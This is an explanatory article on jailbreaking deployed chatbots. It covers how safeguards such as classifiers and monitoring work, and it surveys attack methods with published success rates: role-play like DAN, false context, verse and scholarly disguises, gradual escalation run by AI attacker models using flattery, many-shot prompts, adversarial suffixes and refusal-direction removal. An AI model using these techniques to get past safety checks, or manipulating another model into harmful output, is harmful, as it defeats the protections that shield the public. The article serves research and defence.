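# Jailbreaking of deployed language models: how safeguards fail, what capability they hide, and how developers decide what to release

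## What is a jailbreak, and what does it bypass?

A large language model is a program that generates text, and most people use one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that run these chatbots limit what they will help with, so that they don't write ransomware or explain how to make a nerve agent. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a deployed model to produce output that those limits are meant to prevent. The attacker types text into the same box that everyone else uses, so the attack requires no access to the company's servers and often no special software.

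The word "jailbreak" comes from older computing, possibly from Unix, where a "jail" is a walled-off part of the file system that a program is not supposed to leave. iPhone owners gave it its modern sense when they began removing Apple's restrictions to install software Apple had not approved, and owners of Sony's PlayStation Portable used it for much the same thing. ChatGPT users adopted the word soon after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Many early jailbreaks were role-play, in which the user asked the model to play a character to whom the rules did not apply. Kumari's newspaper guide *Explained* (November 2026) still gives one of these, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), as an example. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recall in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that such simple tricks worked on widely deployed models like GPT-3.5-Turbo. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which alters its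 software, a jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged, so the next conversation starts with every restriction in place.

### Where the capability comes from

Developers build a model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, including books, websites, scientific papers and computer code. After each round, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a computer program takes some knowledge of the subject, so a model that predicts well learns a fair amount of both chemistry and programming. Nobody selects these skills one at a time, and much of the knowledge that helps someone exploit a security flaw also helps someone repair it.

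A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not dependably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage of training, where they show it example conversations, score its answers and adjust its parameters towards the answers that score well. Part of this stage is safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Safety training mostly changes which skills the model uses in its answers, and leaves the skills themselves largely in place. Pretraining and the later stage overlap a little. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits some of the improvement in the model's behaviour to the mix of its pretraining data.

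Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. It rated Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and said that Fable 5 gives its users no such unique offensive ability. If both claims are true, the safeguards account for the difference, and someone who bypassed all of them would have something close to Mythos 5.

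### One request, from login to log file

Suppose a user pastes a few hundred lines of code into a chatbot and asks it to find the security flaws. Security people call this task dual use because it is routine work for someone who maintains the code but also a first step for someone who plans to attack it. Companies handle such a request differently, so the sequence described here is a composite, drawn mainly from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

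Account checks come first and use what the company knows about a user, such as identity, organisation and past violations, to decide which capabilities that user can reach. Anthropic manually vets some customers with a business need and lets them use models without the real-time filters applied to everyone else, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers first. It has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. These checks are weaker when another business builds its own product on the model, because the developer may not know who the end user is. Anthropic suggests that these businesses consider requiring customers to sign up, and that they warn, slow down or suspend repeat offenders. They can also send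 Anthropic a scrambled user ID, which helps it trace violations more precisely.

The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the chatbot's role, tone and rules, then goes in front of the request. The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the pasted code as a single stream of text. The system prompt can steer the answer, but it cannot block anything because it works only as far as the model follows it.

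Next comes the input classifier, a smaller, separate AI system that judges whether a request is harmful. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to tell apart four kinds of use:

- prohibited use, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models would miss;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find;
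- benign use, such as debugging.

The user's request could fall under the second heading or the third, depending on how well hidden the flaws are. If the classifier blocks it, Fable 5's users get a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier often lacks the information it needs to judge such a request. Anthropic says a legitimate security test differs from a break-in by its context, including who is doing the work and who authorised it. The text of a request rarely establishes this, and a user can lie about it.

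If the request gets through, the main model reads the whole stream of text and writes a reply. Safety training takes effect at this step, and the model may answer fully, answer in part or decline. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other reply, not through a separate mechanism, so the wording of the prompt can change whether it refuses.

An output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic's version scores the text at every token (a word or part of a word) and can stop an answer midway. This can catch a disguised request that looked innocent at the input stage, because the answer may still look harmful.

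Monitoring continues after the reply has been sent. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, Anthropic can run more powerful classifiers than it could in real time and look for patterns of misuse. It cannot recall an answer, but it can learn that a jailbreak is in circulation. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers to fix a vulnerability within one to ten days. OpenAI also monitors Astra's use of tools, but for misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by the user.

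Researchers have concentrated on the middle of this sequence. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types: filters on the input, instructions in the system prompt, further training of the model, interventions while it generates text, and filters on the output. They leave out account checks and later monitoring, though developers rely on both.

### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak prompt can get past the input classifier, the model's tendency to refuse, and the output classifier. If a product has all three, the prompt must get past them together. This is difficult because wording that persuades the model not to refuse may still trigger a classifier, and text scrambled enough to evade the classifiers may make no sense to the model. A prompt cannot create a vetted account or delete a log, so Anthropic treats abuse of trusted users' exemptions and theft of the model's parameters as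 separate threats.

Xu and colleagues give the core of the idea in symbols. Let *M* be a safety-trained model, treated as a function from prompts to responses, and let *P* be a harmful prompt that *M* would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to get a new prompt, *T*(*P*), and the model returns the response *R* = *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(*R*, *P*) = true,

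that is, if the response fulfils the malicious intent of the original request. The judge compares *R* with *P* and ignores *T*(*P*), because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A helpful reply to the disguise counts for nothing unless it also serves the request underneath.

The formula makes two simplifications that matter in practice. *M* stands for the model alone, so the formula omits the classifiers around it unless *M* means the whole product. The verdict is a plain yes or no, whereas real answers range from vague to expert. Usage also varies on whether a failed attempt counts as a jailbreak. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as input "intended to circumvent safety constraints", which includes failed attempts, but most people who announce a jailbreak mean one that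 worked.

People often confuse jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker, with prompt injection, where the attacker is usually a third party and the user may be the victim. A chatbot that reads web pages or emails takes in text written by strangers, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content. Some job applicants, for example, have put hidden instructions in white text in their CVs to get higher scores from screening software. They are not extracting dangerous knowledge, and vetting the user would not stop them, because the user is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. The software developer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has insisted on the distinction. The terms do overlap, because people also speak of direct prompt injection when a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

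Fine-tuning differs from jailbreaking because it changes the model's parameters. Someone trains the model further to remove its refusals, after which ordinary requests work without any trick. Anyone with an open-weight model, whose parameters are available to download, can do this. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their survey by assuming that the attacker cannot do it. Laboratories also keep "helpful-only" models, which have not been trained to refuse, for comparison in testing. A demonstration that fine-tuning removed an open-weight model's refusals is therefore weak evidence about how hard a hosted chatbot is to jailbreak.

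Some definitions of jailbreaking also include extracting a system prompt. In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its internal guidelines and its codename, Sydney. Such leaks can embarrass a company that wanted to keep its instructions secret, but they do not give users access to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to prevent their extraction.

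### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Successful jailbreaks differ enormously in what they unlock. Anthropic's June 2026 method of sorting them starts with the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests. Cybersecurity requests, for example, range from plainly safe through ambiguous to plainly dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, so a threshold right at the edge of the dangerous requests would let some of them through. Anthropic therefore sets it well inside the safe range. The probably harmless requests that this blocks make up the safety margin, which users experience as refusals of reasonable questions. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier launch.

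A minor jailbreak gets the model to comply with requests in that band, or sometimes with the ambiguous requests beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces a specific harmful behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours with one technique.

These labels conflate how harmful the output is with how much of it a single technique unlocks. For example, Anthropic classes the finding that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 as minor because weaker models could produce the same results in its tests, though it also has an interest in using the milder label. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* refers to "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak" behind the US government's intervention. Both descriptions could be right, since "minor" is about harm and "narrow" is about breadth.

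Later proposals score breadth separately. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft rating scheme for comment. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scheme scores breadth from zero, for a technique that works on only one action or target, to three, for one that works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, instead counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report focused on techniques that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. A prompt that extracted such answers to 60% of the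 questions would be universal by Anthropic's wording but not by FAR.AI's, so different testers' counts of "universal jailbreaks" can't be compared directly.

### Why long projects need breadth

Breadth matters most when the harm takes many steps. Anthropic's 2025 report deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and focuses on people with a basic scientific education who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A narrow jailbreak would help such a person with one step but not the next. Suppose the project involves 24 questions and the technique succeeds on three in four, which is FAR.AI's threshold. Six questions remain unanswered, and any of them could be essential. The technique also has to keep working throughout the project while the company tries to block it, and the user's accounts have to survive monitoring. The answers have to be right too, because a novice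 would struggle to notice errors.

Anthropic has some evidence on how much harder it is to find a jailbreak that works on many questions than one that works on a single question. It ran a public challenge in which red-teamers, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind an earlier version of its classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Some of the others presumably lost interest, so the drop somewhat overstates the difficulty. Even those who already had seven answers needed at least three hours of active effort to get the last one. The techniques that counted as universal still had to be adapted from one question to the next.

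Anthropic concedes the main exception to this argument, which is that a user might get a complete plan from a model in a short session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic thought this less likely than sustained use and provisionally left it out of its primary analysis. The exception seems to matter more in cybersecurity, where a single unknown flaw in widely used software can be enough for a serious attack. For that reason, Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak that is narrow or unreliable.

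## How do users get past a chatbot's safeguards?

Jailbreak prompts exploit a fairly small number of weaknesses. Some mislead the model about who is asking and why. Others put the request in a form that rarely appeared in safety training, build up to it over a conversation, place it inside a very long text, or break it into parts that look harmless. An attacker can also keep sending variations of a request until one gets through, or automate the search. Most prompts that people share combine several of these methods, so it is often hard to tell which one made a prompt succeed.

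### The people who write jailbreaks

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied jailbreaks that ordinary users had written and shared. They collected 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks, which came from 803 accounts. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared a jailbreak only once, which suggests that amateurs did most of the sharing. However, 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active, on Discord, refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved on to newer models as they came out.

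The Reddit forum dedicated to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts in the collection had posted a jailbreak there, so far more people presumably read jailbreaks than posted them.

Shen and colleagues collected the prompts people posted but did not ask why they posted them, though the prompts give some clues. In one group of prompts, users told the chatbot to swear in every sentence, and in others they set up interactive stories, so some users apparently just wanted a less prim chatbot. Annoyance at refusals is an understandable motive when developers deliberately set classifiers so cautiously that they block some harmless requests. Other people enjoy the puzzle, and academics and security firms look for weaknesses to measure and report.

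Some users do intend harm. According to a 2026 report in The Indian Express, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies. The report also describes far-right extremists sharing ideas for AI-generated content that would evade social media moderators.

Hobbyists gain status by posting jailbreaks, but someone who plans to use one for crime has a reason to keep it quiet, because publicity helps the developer block it. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked each other not to post prompts on public sites. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Public collections therefore probably underrepresent the jailbreaks that matter most.

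### False context

A model and the classifiers around it usually cannot verify who is asking or why. Users exploit this through role-play, presenting the request as part of a fiction. They also claim authority they lack, or say that the request is for teaching or a simulation. Some exploit the same weakness through persuasion, using flattery, urgency or appeals to sympathy.

Nearly all the large groups of prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection relied on a false context. The oldest group consisted of DAN (the role-play described earlier) and its close variants. Later groups added claims that the model was running in a special mode or that its knowledge was out of date. The average jailbreak was one and a half times as long as an ordinary prompt, and the longest ones appeared in months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT.

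To test these prompts, the researchers took five from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 69% on average with one. The most effective prompt got answers almost every time. The 41% figure is high partly because the prohibited subjects included political lobbying and legal opinions, which the model often discussed anyway. A few jailbreaks backfired. For example, ChatGPT wrote political campaign emails when asked directly, but under one jailbreak it stayed in its sexualised character and declined.

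These results predate OpenAI's November 2023 update to ChatGPT, after which about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But Shen and colleagues raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 48% to 86% by changing a tenth of the words. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the underlying trick.

Giving a chatbot false context still worked in 2026. According to The Indian Express, researchers at the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network after they told it they were testing the network's defences. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX informed Anthropic. Closing it would deprive genuine testers of a useful tool, because they make the same claim truthfully. The newspaper published this before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its cybersecurity classifiers, so the trick may work less well against that product.

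### Unfamiliar form

Users can disguise a request so that it keeps its meaning but looks nothing like the requests that safety training taught the model to refuse. Attackers have done this with uncommon languages, altered spelling, codes and odd literary styles. The model must still be able to interpret the disguised request.

The best-known recent example is writing the request as a poem. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each of which expressed a harmful request through metaphor and ended with an instruction. They sent each poem once to 25 models, with no follow-up. On average, 62% of the replies were unsafe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to none. The Indian Express reports 31 models, a figure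 that probably comes from a later study by the same group.

The twenty poems were a small sample, and a favourable one because their writers were trying to get past the safeguards. The researchers therefore had a model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard MLCommons test set into verse, using one fixed set of instructions. They sent the original and the verse version of every request to all 25 models. The table shows the share of replies they counted as unsafe.

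| Developer | Plain request | Same request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The paired design gives strong evidence that rewriting requests as verse had a large effect on most models. The paper's title calls the method universal, but Anthropic's smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to plain requests. Within the GPT-5 family, smaller models also gave fewer unsafe replies to the poems than larger ones, possibly because they could not identify the requests in them. But Google's three models all scored between 65% and 67%, regardless of size.

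The scoring is more open to doubt. Three AI models judged the replies, and people checked a sample. One of the paper's examples of an unsafe reply promises a protocol for entering a "veiled sanctum", so a reply could apparently count as a success while speaking in metaphor and falling far short of usable instructions. Bisconti and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound, but they acknowledge that AI judges tend to label too many replies unsafe, which would inflate the figures. Outsiders can't easily settle this because the group withheld its prompts on security grounds. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, Schneier argued that the group should release its data.

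Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) extended the idea beyond verse in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, disguising harmful requests as scholarship, such as analyzing a folk tale or resolving a theological dispute. They tested 31 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Plain requests drew unsafe replies about 4% of the time and disguised ones about 55%. The rate for disguised requests ranged from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash.

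Two models that resisted verse well did much worse against scholarly disguises. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 0.6% on the converted poems to 25.5%, and that of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b rose from 9% to 56%. The panels of judges differed slightly, but gaps of this size suggest that resistance to one unfamiliar style does not carry over to another. The scholarly disguises also give the model an elaborate task to complete, so style alone may not explain the results.

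The 55% may be too high, because Galisai and colleagues told their judges to count doubtful replies as unsafe. The highest rate for any subject was 69%, for advice about elections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe replies in the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where the average over all models was 57%. These figures date from spring 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

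### Gradual escalation

A model reads the whole conversation before it writes each reply. An attacker can therefore start with something innocent and move towards the real goal in small steps that each look like a natural follow-up to the last. Ten messages later, the model may answer a question it would have refused at the start.

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver had AI models carry out this kind of attack. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In each conversation, the attacker received one of 70 harmful requests, along with advice on persuasion and on handling refusals. It opened with a simple greeting and exchanged ten rounds of messages with one of nine target models, without human intervention. Three models scored every reply from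 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. On a sample of 100 replies, their average scores agreed closely with those of the three researchers.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests (68 of 70) that earned the top score in at least one pairing of attacker and target, not the share of conversations that succeeded. Results varied widely by target. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to about 3% of the requests, OpenAI's o4-mini to 34%, GPT-4o to 61% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

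The conversation clearly made a difference, since the same requests scored below 0.6 on average when put directly to the targets. The attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in 85% of their messages, claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and posed a hypothetical situation in 66%. After getting what they had asked for, the attackers DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

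Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning ability is essential to the attack. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-V3, a model without it, obtained the top score in only four of 900 replies, though this is evidence from a single model. Reasoning ability was also not enough on its own. Qwen3 235B, one of the four reasoning models, succeeded on just 13% of the requests because it often revealed its tactics to the target, or got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

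The targets date from 2024 and 2025, so the experiment shows that gradual escalation worked on many models of that period but provides little evidence about later ones. The researchers also tested a simple countermeasure, attaching a fixed reminder to every incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had moved towards harm. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked with ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages drew a top-scoring reply. The researchers did not measure how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

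### Very long prompts and split tasks

A user can also get past safeguards with a single long message. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, so a user can paste in a few sample letters and get another in the same style. An attacker can fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model will continue the pattern and comply too. Researchers call this many-shot jailbreaking, and it became practical once models could take in very long texts. Galisai and colleagues suggest that long, distracting prompts may work because developers include too few long texts in the later stages of training.

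Long prompts can help users get past safeguards even without harmful examples. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) surrounded harmful requests with long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving. They tested this attack on four reasoning models using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% on Grok 3 mini, and 94% on both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Many people had expected reasoning to make models safer by letting them consider whether to refuse.

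The same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, resisted nearly all of the gradual escalation in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment. Some of the difference in results arises because the two teams used different requests and Hagendorff's team counted only the most detailed replies as successes. But 3% and 94% are so far apart that it is hard to call a model "resistant to jailbreaks" without naming the attack.

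Users can also split a harmful task into small requests. Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary steps, so a model or filter that judges each step separately may not detect the harm. Hagendorff and colleagues cite work from 2024 that spread the pieces of a malicious request through one conversation. Galisai and colleagues tested a related disguise on models from 2025 and 2026, which scatters the request through a text and asks the model to reconstruct the meaning. All the disguises they tested had success rates between 37% and 65%. An attacker who asks for the pieces separately has to know how to divide the project and combine the answers, so that method favours people who already understand the subject.

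### Repeated attempts and automated search

Chatbots usually generate text with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. Slightly rewording the prompt can also change the result. Users don't need to understand the model to do this, and they can keep trying unless the company suspends their account. Repeated attempts remain useful against any safeguard that fails some of the time, including those on current models.

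Published success rates often don't show how many attempts were made. Bisconti and colleagues sent each prompt once, so a persistent attacker might do better than their table suggests. Hagendorff and colleagues turned the randomness off, but they ran 36 conversations for each request, one for every pairing of attacker and target. Even for cybercrime, the category with the most top scores, only about 8% of replies got one. Still, almost every request got a detailed answer in at least one of its 36 conversations.

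Automated search improves on blind repetition by using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. The best-known early example comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for text that, when added to a harmful request, made the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing, because a model that starts this way tends to go on to answer. They developed these strings on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial chatbots that they could reach only through the normal interface. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude.

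Those percentages are from 2023. The strings usually looked like gibberish, and Hagendorff and colleagues note that filters can easily detect such abnormal text. Major developers also use attacks of this type to test and train their models, according to the German broadcaster DW, which reports that the poetry experiments grew out of this research. Poems use ordinary language, so a filter that looks for gibberish would not catch them.

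More recent automated attacks also tend to use readable prompts. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes "investigator" models, which researchers train by rewarding them for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour. The survey reports high success rates against leading models. Some investigators with only about a billion parameters jailbroke much larger models, so an attacker's model evidently doesn't need to match its target in general ability.

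### How much skill an attack takes

Copying a jailbreak from a forum takes no skill, but the jailbreak may no longer work. Writing a new one by hand takes some feel for how models respond and a willingness to fail repeatedly. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, watched 92 people with varied backgrounds try to do this, then used what they learned to build a prototype that generated jailbreak prompts automatically.

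Automation changes who needs the skill to attack a model. Zou and colleagues' attack required machine-learning expertise, at least from whoever first ran the search. Galisai and colleagues disguised a whole test set using only an existing model and a set of instructions, without adjusting anything for particular targets. The Indian Express reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models in 2025.

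Hagendorff and colleagues describe jailbreaking as now accessible to non-experts, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. When they simply told one model to jailbreak another, it did not appear able to. The attack worked after they wrote detailed instructions and refined them through extensive testing, and the attacking models then mostly used the persuasive strategies those instructions suggested. A novice with a copy of the instructions could run the attack, but the researchers did not publish them, and a novice would have trouble writing them from scratch.

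Most of these tests also end once a judge accepts the reply. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers for accuracy but could not check them all, and they warn that some of the jailbroken models' answers may be fabricated. Automating the attack does not help a novice spot such errors.

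## Why does safety training leave gaps?

A model trained to refuse a request may refuse it in plain English but answer it when it is written in verse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. The first, "competing objectives", is that developers train a model towards several goals, and a prompt can set those goals against each other. The second, "mismatched generalisation", is that a model's skills extend to many kinds of text that its safety training never covered.

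### Conflicting goals and uncovered ground

Safety training can leave gaps when a model has competing objectives. Suppose a developer trains a tutoring chatbot to give hints on homework but never answers. A pupil asks it to solve an equation and adds that the reply must be a single number. No hint fits that format, so the chatbot must either ignore the pupil's instruction or break the homework rule. Developers also reward models for following harmless instructions, and a request for a short reply looks harmless. If the chatbot's habit of following such instructions is stronger than the homework rule, it gives the pupil the answer.

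Suppose all the training examples for the homework rule were in English and the pupil writes in Welsh. The model can process the question because it learned Welsh in pretraining, but the rule may or may not carry over from English. If it doesn't, the failure is called mismatched generalisation.

Some of the conflict between goals comes from the training method. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it rewarded answers that people preferred but also penalised the model for answering very differently from its pretrained version. Wei and colleagues argue that this forces a trade-off between safety and pretraining in models of any size.

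To test their explanations, the researchers tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, so the companies' safety training had presumably targeted such requests. They labelled the replies by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a successful attack, whatever its quality. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none.

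Two attacks relied on competing objectives, and the researchers tested each against a control. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when they told it to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase, and 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when they gave it rules banning the usual wording of a refusal, and none when they reversed those rules. The evidence from Claude is weaker, because the opening-phrase attack never worked on it.

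To test mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues converted requests into a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of these and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the encoded text. Its safety here came from lacking a skill, so the researchers doubt that making models larger will close the gap.

Combining techniques worked best. One combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On each model, at least one attack worked for every request.

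These models are now old, and Wei and colleagues could not inspect how they were trained, so their evidence for the two explanations is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the pair a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) develops the second explanation, mismatched generalisation, by proposing that attacks which fail separately can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the safety training. The results of Galisai and colleagues also fit this explanation well, since two models that mostly resisted harmful requests written in verse did much worse against requests disguised as scholarship.

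### The first few tokens

Safety training may also change little more than the start of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the probability of a complete harmful reply is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability of continuing harmfully after it. Training can make this product tiny by reducing only the first probability. Suppose training cuts the chance of a harmful opening from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the chance of continuing at 0.9. The model will almost always refuse, but an attacker who gets it past the opening will probably get the rest.

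In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the safety-trained and pretrained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. When both versions of a model processed the same harmful replies, their predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 69% of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers made every reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2%. The safety-trained version normally gave almost no harmful replies, but it gave them 42% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when they supplied the first forty.

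Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People who write example answers don't begin with half a harmful reply and then refuse. In the later stage of training, the developer scores the model's own replies. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful continuations that a low score would discourage.

Shallow training would explain why several attacks from the previous section work. Zou and colleagues searched for strings that made the model start by agreeing, and someone who repeats a request is partly waiting for a reply that doesn't open with a refusal. Chatbot users normally can't write the start of a reply, but in 2024 Anthropic offered an interface that allowed this.

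The experiments used models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Later work suggests that the pattern persists under standard training but is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard method that trains a model to prefer some replies over others. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall. Its advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

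*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studied models partway through a harmful reply by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Researchers could clearly distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's internal state at these markers, and the distinction grew clearer as the reply got longer. The signal was much weaker at the reply's ordinary tokens. Information about the harm was apparently available deep into the reply but had little influence on what the model wrote next.

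### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the model's internal states. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts, such as whether a text is positive or negative, seem to correspond to directions in that space.

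In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls refusal. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They calculated this difference at many points in the model and kept the difference that controlled refusal best on separate examples. Then, while the model was running, they either removed this direction from the activations or added more of it.

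"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer once a single direction was removed from their internal activations. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three physical benefits of yoga, it replied that the information could be dangerous.

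The effect varied by model. On another test, erasing the direction produced harmful answers to 79% of requests from Qwen 7B but only 23% from Llama-2 7B. When the researchers also removed Llama-2's default system prompt, which contained safety guidelines, its rate rose to 80%. The prompt apparently helped Llama-2 refuse even with the direction erased.

Erasing the direction requires access to the model's parameters, which a chatbot's users don't have, but a prompt may have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues took one gibberish string, of the kind that Zou and colleagues' program finds, and added it to 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to roughly its level for harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. In the parts of the model that contributed most to the direction, attention shifted from the harmful instruction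 to the string. The researchers tested only one string on one small model, however, and could not tell whether the direction represented refusal or something like danger.

Researchers still use the technique. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for instance, applies it to the newer open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a single direction explains refusal. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model can't do the task or the request is too vague, and finds a different direction for each. Still, pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions seem to share a common core, and each adds its own features.

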